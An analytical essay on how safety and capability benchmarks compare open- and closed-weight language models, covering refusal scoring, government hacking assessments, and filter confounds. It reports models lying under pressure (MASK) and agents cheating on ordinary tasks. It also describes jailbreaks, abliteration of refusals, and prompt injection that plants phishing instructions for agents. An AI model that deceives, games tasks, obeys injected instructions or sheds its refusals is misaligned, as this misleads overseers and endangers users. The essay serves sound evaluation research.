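### The base model as a common cause

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, object that principal components and IRT don't account for which base a model came from. In their causal diagram, the base model affects every capability, and the capabilities affect the benchmark scores. They treat fine-tuning as an intervention that changes some of the capabilities. Two capabilities can correlate across models just because a strong base raises both.

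A correlation between capability and safety can mislead when it pools models built on different bases. For example, suppose two models built on base X have capability scores of 40 and 50 and safety scores of 60 and 55, while two built on base Y have capability scores of 70 and 80 and safety scores of 80 and 75. Across all four models, safety rises with capability. But between the two models on each base, the one that scores ten points higher on capability scores five points lower on safety. To learn what further training does, an analyst should compare models built on the same base.

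Jin and colleagues used a public leaderboard of 4,576 models and six capability benchmarks. The leaderboard often listed an already fine-tuned model as the base, so they had to infer the original base, which they could do for 3,360 entries. They ran a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of the eight most common bases. Five bases gave nearly the same components, but the other three gave clearly different ones, a difference that a single capability score for the whole leaderboard does not show.

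For bases with similar components, Jin and colleagues assume that

$$x = Gz, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j} w^{(k)}_{ji}\, z_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x$ holds a model's benchmark scores and $z$ its hidden capabilities. The matrix $G$, which turns capabilities into scores, is the same for every base. The weights $w^{(k)}_{ji}$, which say how strongly capability $j$ feeds into capability $i$, may differ from one base $k$ to another, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever affects capability $i$ directly. The differences between bases are what allow the method to work out which capability feeds into which.

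For models built from four Qwen and Llama bases, the best fit was a chain from general reasoning to instruction following to advanced mathematics. Of the three, general reasoning tracked pretraining compute most closely. As a check, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three of the bases on about 500 instruction-following examples, and mathematics scores rose. A mathematics score therefore partly reflects how well post-training taught the model to follow instructions, which is another reason not to treat a finished model's capability score as a measure of its base.

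When Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more base models, the second and third factors in the chain stayed the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The most natural candidate for base capability therefore depended on which base models were in the data. None of the six benchmarks tests safety, so applying this approach to safety scores would require safety results for many fine-tuned versions of each base model.

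### What the adjustments assume

Statistical formulas for uncertainty usually treat each model as independent evidence. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard, points out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* came from only eight developers, and eight of them were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the ETHICS correlation of about 0.64 to 0.92 if all 26 models are independent, and about 0.28 to 0.97 if each developer counts as one observation. The right interval is probably somewhere in between. For the correlation of −0.31 with human-written jailbreaks, the interval includes zero even if all 26 models are treated as independent.

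Careful modeling helps with some of this. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently scores rise with model size across groups of entries, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The figure was 0.53 for raw scores but 0.97 for a general factor estimated after accounting for differences between groups. About 40% of the variance in scores was associated with model size and about 9% with who had submitted the model. The 9% reflects submitters' documentation habits and other traits as well as their training practices, so it is not an estimate of the effect of post-training.

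Comparing models within a base requires several models known to share that base. For a closed-weight model, outsiders often don't know the base or which of the developer's other models were built on it. If each closed model has its own base, controlling for the base removes all the differences between the models, including those caused by post-training. The finished model may also change over time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one hosted model whose results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions within two months, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation.

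Principal components, the regression above and the model of Jin and colleagues all add up effects in fixed proportions. But in the previous section, the rate of harmful success was capability multiplied by compliance. Raising capability by 0.1 therefore raises harmful success by 0.02 for a model that attempts 20% of harmful tasks, and by 0.06 for one that attempts 60%. No single slope is right for both, so a linear adjustment for capability will subtract too much from one model's score and too little from the other's. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but this fails for a model that refuses everything, because its rate of harmful success is zero and zero has no logarithm.

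Adjusting for capability means comparing open and closed models of equal capability, which can be done directly only at levels where both kinds exist. Suppose the open models in a dataset have capability scores from 20 to 60, and their safety scores rise steadily from 40 to 60 over that range. A closed model scores 90 on capability and 70 on safety. If the open models' trend continues, a model that capable should score 75 on safety, so the closed model is 5 points less safe than expected. If safety levels off at 60, the closed model is 10 points safer than expected. An analyst can't tell which is right from these data because they include no open model with a capability score above 60, and adding questions to each benchmark wouldn't help. The analyst can restrict the comparison to capability levels where both kinds of model exist, but this may exclude the strongest closed models, which are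 often the ones people most want to know about.

### Building the separation into the test

Some tests avoid the need for adjustment by measuring the safety property in a way that capability affects less. A simple case in *Safetywashing* is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{E\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[p_c(1 - p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

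where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24 because of the second term. A model that is always 85% confident and right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, yet its score is about 0.06. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. Using the calibration error alone cut the correlation to 0.20, with no regression needed.

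Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did something similar for honesty. Developers had often used TruthfulQA and similar tests as evidence of honesty, although a model can fail them through ignorance. MASK separates what is true, what the model believes and what it states under pressure. For the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, for example, the testers ask the model neutral questions to establish its belief, and repeat them to check that the answers are consistent. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to contradict that belief. A judge model converts each reply into a position on the claim, and a program compares the positions. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief.

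The benchmark has 1,500 such examples, and Ren and colleagues ran it on 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5%, Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, have open weights, and they were near opposite ends of the range. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences in honesty probably come from design choices and fine-tuning rather than from pretraining alone. Placing an instruction to be honest before the prompt raised the honesty score of the small Llama-2-7B by 12 points.

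The automated pipeline agreed with human labels on only 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. Capability also affects the lying rate through the definition of a lie, because a model without a consistent belief has none to contradict, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. For example, a weak model that had a belief on 50% of the examples and lied on 60% of those would have an overall lying rate of 30%. A strong model that had a belief on 90% and lied on half of those would have a rate of 45%, even though it would lie less often when it had a belief to contradict. Some of the −0.60 could come from this effect. Counting only the examples where a model has a consistent belief would remove the problem, and Ren and colleagues do so in a further analysis.

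According to the post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, a model that evades every question should get a lying rate of 0%, and lies of omission count as evasion even though they can mislead. A model that post-training has made evasive could therefore have the same lying rate as one that tells the truth under pressure. The benchmark also reports the shares of honest and evasive responses separately, which would distinguish the two models.

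## How can dangerous capability be compared when one model refuses the task?

In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which refused none of them. Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, relaying TechCrunch's account of the test, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both fields. Because the hacking benchmark was unfinished, any estimate of Opus 4.7's hacking skill must rest on other evidence.

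When testers compare the risk that models pose as deployed, refusals count as part of the result. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made this point when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". To compare the models' capability, however, testers have to treat each refusal as a missing observation and decide what to use in its place.

### Three ways to score a refusal

A tester can count a refusal as a failure, drop the task from that model's score, or give the model the task again. Suppose three models face the same 100 hacking tasks. Model X refuses nothing and solves 40. Model Y refuses 50 and solves 30 of the other 50. Model Z refuses 30 and solves 35 of the other 70. The tester then repeats each refused task up to five times. Y attempts 10 of the 50 tasks it had refused and solves 5, while Z attempts all 30 and solves 20. In the last column below, a task that the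 model refused every time counts as a failure.

| Model | Refusals count as failures | Refused tasks dropped | Refused tasks retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Y | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Z | 35% | 50% | 55% |

Which model comes first depends on the rule. Counting refusals as failures measures what a user would get by asking once and giving up. Retrying measures what a more persistent user would get, and the result depends on the number of tries, since a sixth might have changed Y's result again. With an agent, a retry can also give the model a second chance at the task itself, because it may have worked for an hour before refusing.

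If refused tasks are dropped, each model's refusals determine which tasks it is scored on, although this method seems closest to measuring skill. The tester could instead compare X and Y only on the 50 tasks that Y attempted. If X solved 30 of those, the two would tie at 60%. This comparison is fair but covers a narrower range of tasks, since those a cautious model attempts are probably the least alarming.

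Without retries, the results still put limits on skill. If a model solves $k$ of $n$ tasks and refuses $r$, its score with no refusals would satisfy

$$\frac{k}{n} \;\le\; \text{score with no refusals} \;\le\; \frac{k+r}{n}$$

provided that its results on the tasks it did attempt would stay the same. This gives exactly 40% for X, 30% to 80% for Y and 35% to 65% for Z. The ranges overlap, so any of the three could be the most skilled. For a model that refuses 95 tasks and solves 3 of the other 5, the range runs from 3% to 98%, which is hardly better than no test at all. Opus 4.7 was probably near that end of the scale in SaferAI's hacking test.

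Some benchmarks grade refusal and skill on one scale. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes CySecBench, a set of hacking requests with grades that run from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Averaging these grades can be misleading, because a model that refuses half the requests and fully answers the rest can get the same average as one that gives a half-finished answer to everything, even though the second may never produce working code.

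### Testing the closed models twice

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reduced the problem by running closed models in two configurations. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards switched off. CAISI said it did this to reduce refusals and measure maximum capability. For the safeguard tests, it used closed models as the public gets them, including any classifiers the developer had configured.

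CAISI needed only one configuration for GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as someone hosting the model privately might. It did not test Z.ai's own service and warned that results there could differ, especially on safeguards. CAISI tested no model, open or closed, with its refusal training removed.

CAISI reported these scores on its two hacking benchmarks, in percent with standard errors:

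| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each of 16 steps, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

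Partial credit makes refusals harder to see, because a model that refuses halfway earns the same points as one that gets stuck halfway. In the safeguard tests, CAISI therefore counted the messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. The count covered ten ExploitBench tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused on any of them.

The closed models kept their refusal training during the capability tests, so their scores may still include some refusals, and CAISI does not report how many. GLM-5.2 apparently had no refusals. Any remaining refusals would therefore lower only the closed models' scores, so the true gap in exploit-building skill is probably at least as large as the 17 to 36 points shown in the table.

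Other testers placed GLM-5.2 at about the same level. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found the two similar on short hacking tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, put it in the same range as Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable.

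### Refusing the question but doing the work

CAISI's second set of safeguard results looks quite different from the first. CAISI wrote 30 single questions about hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request is not framed as overtly malicious.

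GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured only compliance and detail here, so these results do not show whether the answers were correct.

SaferAI's finding of no refusals is therefore compatible with CAISI's finding of many, since a task can ask for a working exploit without mentioning a victim. The same pattern may hold for GLM-5.3, the model's successor. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of the 13 multistage attack scenarios Irregular gave it. But it does have some safeguards, which simple techniques bypassed in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for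 Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

An analyst who multiplies capability by compliance has to measure both on the same kind of task. Suppose GLM-5.2 complied with 10% of the openly malicious questions. Multiplying that rate by its ExploitBench score of 21.4% would give about 2%. But the model attempted every exploit task CAISI checked, so the right figure for those tasks is about 21%.

A comparison of risk as deployed would need ExploitBench scores for the closed models with their public safeguards on, which CAISI did not publish. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% with its filters off. If the public version's safeguards cut that score by more than 44%, a user who wanted exploits and didn't try to defeat the safeguards would get better results from GLM-5.2. For Mythos Preview, the cut would have to exceed about 63%. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 makes a cut of that size plausible for Anthropic's public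 models, although it used a different benchmark and an earlier version.

A capability score can mislead even when the model refuses nothing. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, and since it refused none, its failures on the other ten reflect a lack of skill or a problem with the setup. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Its successes there were harder to interpret because code memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could sometimes compare the altered code with the memorized original, which is little help in finding a flaw nobody has seen before. Irregular has observed closed models doing this too.

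### Kimi K3 and the second score for GLM-5.2

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a new leading open-weight model, which was being tested two weeks after CAISI completed its assessment. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, with the weights to follow by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI again switched off the system-level safeguards of the US closed models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

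The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact ExploitBench percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

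The network attack takes place in a simulated company with about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers put there for the attacker to find.

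The assessment is also narrower than the one for GLM-5.2, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted meant the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the estimates for other models draw on more tasks from more areas. The 76.2% is an average over the most recent leading models, so the difference from Mythos Preview's 57.2% in the earlier report shouldn't be read as improvement in the same models.

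GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the first assessment and 24.4% in the second. Refusals probably do not explain the difference, because CAISI saw none on the tasks it checked. Chance is possible but not very likely, since the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if the second score is as precise as the first. A change of setup could be responsible, because CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, for the first assessment, but the institutes do not explain the difference. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives Z.ai's own result as 24.4%, the same as the second score.

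Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 whichever score one uses, by about 8 points or about 11. Two models only two or three points apart could easily change order between assessments, even if neither ever refused.

The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 might do well on general benchmarks but much worse on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, one developer's system-level safeguards limited what another developer's model learned to do. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking.

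### Helpful-only versions

CAISI's method removes the filters but leaves the refusals that training put into the weights. A helpful-only model, which the developer trains to assist without refusing, would lack most of those refusals. An outside tester can get a helpful-only version of a closed model only if the developer agrees to share it. Even CAISI, which had access to closed models without their filters, reported no results for a version without refusal training.

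Developers have reasons to be careful with such versions. Fasano and colleagues recount that Anthropic released even the ordinary Mythos Preview only to a limited group of trusted defenders, because of what attackers could do with it. A leaked copy that never refused would be even more dangerous.

A tester can remove an open-weight model's refusals without asking its developer, either by training the model further or by abliterating it, which means editing the weights directly. Refusals are therefore easiest to remove from open models, which tend to refuse less often. Removing them only from the open models would also bias the comparison, because refusals would still lower the closed models' scores.

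A helpful-only version may also differ from the released model in skill. If the developer branched it off before the last rounds of training, it lacks whatever those rounds taught. Suppressing refusals by editing the weights can damage other abilities. Training a model to comply on worked examples of harmful tasks may teach it new skills.

Evaluators can check whether the two versions are equally skilled by giving both harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as repairing faulty programs. Suppose the released model solves 60% of the repair tasks and 30% of the hacking tasks, and the helpful-only version solves 60% and 50%. The equal repair scores suggest the 20-point rise in hacking comes from the missing refusals. If the helpful-only version solved only 50% of the repair tasks, it would probably have lost some skill, and its 50% on hacking would understate what the released model could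 do without its refusals.

### When getting past a refusal makes the answer worse

Testers who can't get a helpful-only version sometimes use a jailbreak to make the released model cooperate, but the jailbreak can reduce the capability they are trying to measure. The 2024 StrongREJECT paper found that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. Answers got worse even from a model that already complied with harmful requests, so refusals could not explain the decline.

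CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2 using a different measure, the number of keywords relevant to the request in each response. Public jailbreaks often made responses less detailed in both hacking and biology. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than the 2024 result because GLM-5.2 still had its refusal training. A jailbreak that made the model more likely to treat a request as harmful would also lead to shorter and vaguer answers.

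Using a jailbreak to stop a closed model from refusing can distort its comparison with an open model that complies without one. Suppose the closed model would solve 60% of hacking tasks if it never refused. With a jailbreak, it attempts 90% of them, but its success rate on those falls to 40%, for a score of 36%. The open model attempts every task and solves 45%, so it ranks first even though the closed model is more skilled.

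The tester can estimate how much the jailbreak lowers the closed model's score by adding it to harmless tasks that the model would do anyway. If the score on those tasks falls from 75% to 50%, the jailbreak eliminates a third of the model's successes. Dividing the 40% success rate on hacking tasks by two-thirds gives 60%, the correct figure in this example. The correction assumes that the jailbreak reduces success by the same proportion on both kinds of task and that the tasks the model still refuses are no harder than the rest.

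## Are closed models safer than open ones, or tested with more protection?

Safeguard tests measure refusals, which interfere with capability tests. In published comparisons, a closed model's result usually reflects its service's filters as well as its training, while open models are tested without filters. The comparisons then describe the gap as one between closed and open models. For example, when a new public tracker of safety tests appeared in December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models fared worst.

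### One hospital robot, 72 models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or reply with a plan built from 11 robot skills. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open ones.

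Nakao and Takemoto gave every model the same room, instructions and judge, and turned off extended reasoning wherever they could. But they did not equalize protection, because they ran the open models on their own machines and reached the closed ones through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs). Any filter on those services improved the closed models' scores.

The two groups also differed in age and size. The open group included Llama 3 models from 2024 and models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, while most of the closed models were recent flagships or smaller versions of them. Newer models tended to break the principles less often, with a correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate across all 72 models. The oldest closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%, about the same as the worst open models.

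To separate size from age, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 of the open models:

$$\hat{V} = 0.692 - 0.105\,z_{\text{size}} - 0.130\,z_{\text{date}}$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the predicted violation rate, and each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a model exceeds the average open model in size (on a logarithmic scale) or release date. The predicted rate is 69% for an average open model, 46% for one that is one standard deviation above average on both measures, and 22% for one that is two above on both. The last figure is slightly below the median for closed models.

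Size and age therefore matter a lot among open models. But the regression includes no closed models, whose sizes outsiders generally don't know, so it can't show how much of the 49-point gap would remain between models of equal size. Age alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because when Nakao and Takemoto drew a trend line over time for each group, the lines were roughly parallel and the closed one was lower throughout. The remaining possible causes are size, filters and post-training, which the study can't separate.

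Among Google's models, the closed Gemini family averaged 28.0% and the open Gemma family averaged 64.4%. Differences between companies can't explain that gap, but model size might, since the Gemma models in the study go down to one billion parameters. The Gemma models also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 25 points compared with 8 for Gemini.

Fourteen of the 46 open models are medical versions of general models such as Llama 3, so the 46 are also not independent pieces of evidence. Medical training lowered the violation rate in seven of the fourteen pairs and by 3.4 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. These versions probably didn't create the gap between open and closed models, but counting them separately makes the open group look larger than it is.

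The closed models did not get their low violation rates simply by refusing everything. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and found almost no correlation (−0.10) across the 72 models between how often a model broke the principles and how often it refused harmless instructions. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions with the lowest violation rates tended to refuse more harmless instructions. This pattern resembles the refusal-strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found across benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nearly half.

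### When the request includes a picture

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a testing toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared text-only tests with tests that include images. Models of every tier were less safe with images, and closed models' safety advantage over open ones grew. Like the robot study, the toolkit runs open models locally and reaches closed ones through APIs.

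A filter that helped equally with text and images would produce a constant gap, so it couldn't explain one that grows. The cause would have to be a difference between the models themselves or a filter that works better on images than on text. Developers of closed models may well have put more work into training on images. But some attacks split a harmful request between a picture and the accompanying words, and Zhang and colleagues found that only models with reasoning caught these. If more of the closed models used reasoning, some of the growth comes from that.

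The safety ranking also changed with the kind of risk, and no model was safest in every category of severe risk that Zhang and colleagues tested. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a highly ranked open-weight model, came last on manipulation, while some models with low overall ranks ranked first in other categories. A company concerned mainly with one category would miss these differences if it looked only at an average.

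### Security when an agent reads hostile text

An agent can also cause harm when its user has asked for nothing wrong. For example, a travel assistant might read a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to add a phishing link to the itinerary. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 34 models resist such attacks. It set up ten imaginary agents at the moment of attack and gave each model the same text to continue. The 210 attacks it used were the strongest of 194,331 that 947 recruited players produced in a closed trial of a hacking game. A model's vulnerability score runs from 0, if no attack achieves anything, to 1, if every attack succeeds completely.

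The top-ranked models were closed, led by Claude Haiku 4.5. Bazinska and colleagues caution that the ranking compares the security of whole systems with that of bare models, because closed services typically add guardrails around the model and they tested the open models directly.

Guardrails may make a closed model look more secure than it is, but they can't explain a case where an open model does better. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the best open model (0.34), did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. But that comparison is uneven because only Kimi was reasoning, and reasoning made most models more secure.

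In one part of the benchmark, every model had the same kind of extra protection: it checked its own output for signs of an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 still came first. This comparison is fairer than one between a protected system and an unprotected model, but it is not completely equal, because a better model is also better at checking its output. Any guardrails on the closed services also presumably stayed on.

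Bazinska and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be more secure. They suggest that these models follow their developer's instructions better and are less likely to confuse them with instructions from elsewhere. Capability is therefore another confounder in ranking open and closed models, since the strongest models are mostly closed. But the two models with the highest capability scores, GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th in security. Size made no clear difference among models without reasoning, although larger open models were safer in the robot study. The two tests measure different skills, since the robot has to refuse its own user, while the travel assistant has to recognize that someone other than the user is giving it instructions.

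### An open model ahead of its closed relatives

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested complete agents in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. In 1,998 tasks, the attacker hid instructions in something the agent would read or use (an indirect attack). In another 1,878, the attacker was the user and directly asked the agent to do something harmful. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in the two scaffolds that were tested with both open and closed models.

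| Scaffold | Model | Weights | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 41.7% | 59.6% |

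In OpenAI's scaffold, the open model was the hardest to attack, and in OpenClaw the open model was the easiest. The models within each scaffold share the same surrounding program, so the scaffold can't explain either result.

GPT-OSS-120B's lead over its closed relatives is weaker evidence than it appears. Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's scaffold, and kept those that worked. Attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 probably work better on its close relatives, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, than on a model trained differently.

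An attack also counts as successful only if the agent completes the whole harmful task, so an agent can pass because it isn't capable enough to finish. In office workflows, indirect attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 50.8% against GPT-5.4. In medical services the order reversed, with 62.1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 37.5% for GPT-5.4. If GPT-OSS-120B were simply more cautious, its results would probably not vary so much, and Chen and colleagues do not consider it secure.

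Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are more susceptible to direct misuse. Their results support this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for open models in general. Direct attacks succeeded less often against GPT-OSS-120B than against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in the same scaffold, and slightly less often than against the closed Gemini 3 Pro in Google's scaffold (47.9%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of 59.6% is almost the same as GPT-5.2's 58.8%, although GPT-5.2 did much better in OpenClaw.

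### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that deliberately compares guarded systems with bare models. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests closed models at the developer's own endpoint, where customers send their requests, and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. The score rewards refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

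Artificial Analysis says this design simulates how a motivated person could use each model, which is a good argument for using it to measure risk as deployed. Someone who wants help with a weapon and can't get past a closed service's filters can download an open model and run it without filters. The public can't use the closed service without its filters, and this person would leave out any filter added to the open model, so changing either one for the test would make it less realistic.

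But the index can't show which developer did better post-training. For instance, two models might each refuse 70 of 100 harmful requests through training alone. If the closed developer adds a filter that catches 20 of the remaining 30, the closed model's refusal rate is 90% and the open one's is 70%, even though their refusal training is equally effective.

The launch article distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which helps show where the protection comes from. This distinction can't fully show what the model would do alone, because a filter that acts first keeps blocked requests from reaching the model. If the filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 30 of the 40 that reach it, the model's own refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. To find the actual rate, a tester would need the developer's help to send the 60 blocked requests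 to the model with the filter off.

The design also only partly simulates a motivated person. Anyone able to run an open model without filters can often remove its refusal training too, so the index probably makes open models look safer against such a person than they are. It also makes them look less safe than they are when a company hosts them behind a good filter.

Other testers face the same problem. CAISI left the closed models' filters on in its safeguard tests, so it too compared guarded systems with GLM-5.2 alone. The cloud company Ubicloud says its tests use a "naked model configuration", in which it adds no guardrails to any model. Ubicloud therefore treats every model the same way, but any filters that providers run on their own services remain in place.

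### The same weights with and without a filter

Testing the same model with and without a filter is the cleanest way to measure the filter's contribution. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* does this for Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, two late-2024 Mistral models with downloadable weights. Both earned "Fair" through the API and "Good" with output moderation, which screens a model's answers before the user sees them.

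Without added moderation, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large have the same grade. If a table listed Ministral 8B with moderation and Mistral Large without it, readers would probably conclude that Mistral had trained the smaller model to be safer. Moderation raised both models to the same grade as Llama 3.1 8B without it, but the grades are too broad to show how many harmful answers the moderation stopped.

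Some added protections have a smaller effect. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the 17 robot controllers with violation rates above 80%, placing one in the model's standing instructions and one after each request. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. On one small medical model, the reminders raised refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made the robot useless. A reminder of this kind would explain little of a 49-point gap if it were a closed service's only added protection. A filter could explain more, but nobody has published the robot results with the closed services' filters switched off.

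### Differences between developers

In the robot study and in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, closed services, used as their developers offer them, were generally safer than open models run without filters. These results are useful for choosing between those products, but the claim that closed developers train their models to be safer needs other evidence, and the differences within each group make it doubtful as a general rule.

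Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published an agent safety ranking on December 3, 2026 that covers only open models. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Arena ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each on 15 models. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%. Both have open weights and ran in the same kind of offline sandbox, so neither openness nor the test environment can explain the twelvefold difference. Post-training probably explains much of it, although their base models also differ.

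Closed models also vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Because the requests are harmless, a filter against harmful requests would have little to block. The differences therefore more likely come from the models, and they are evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rather than about closed weights.

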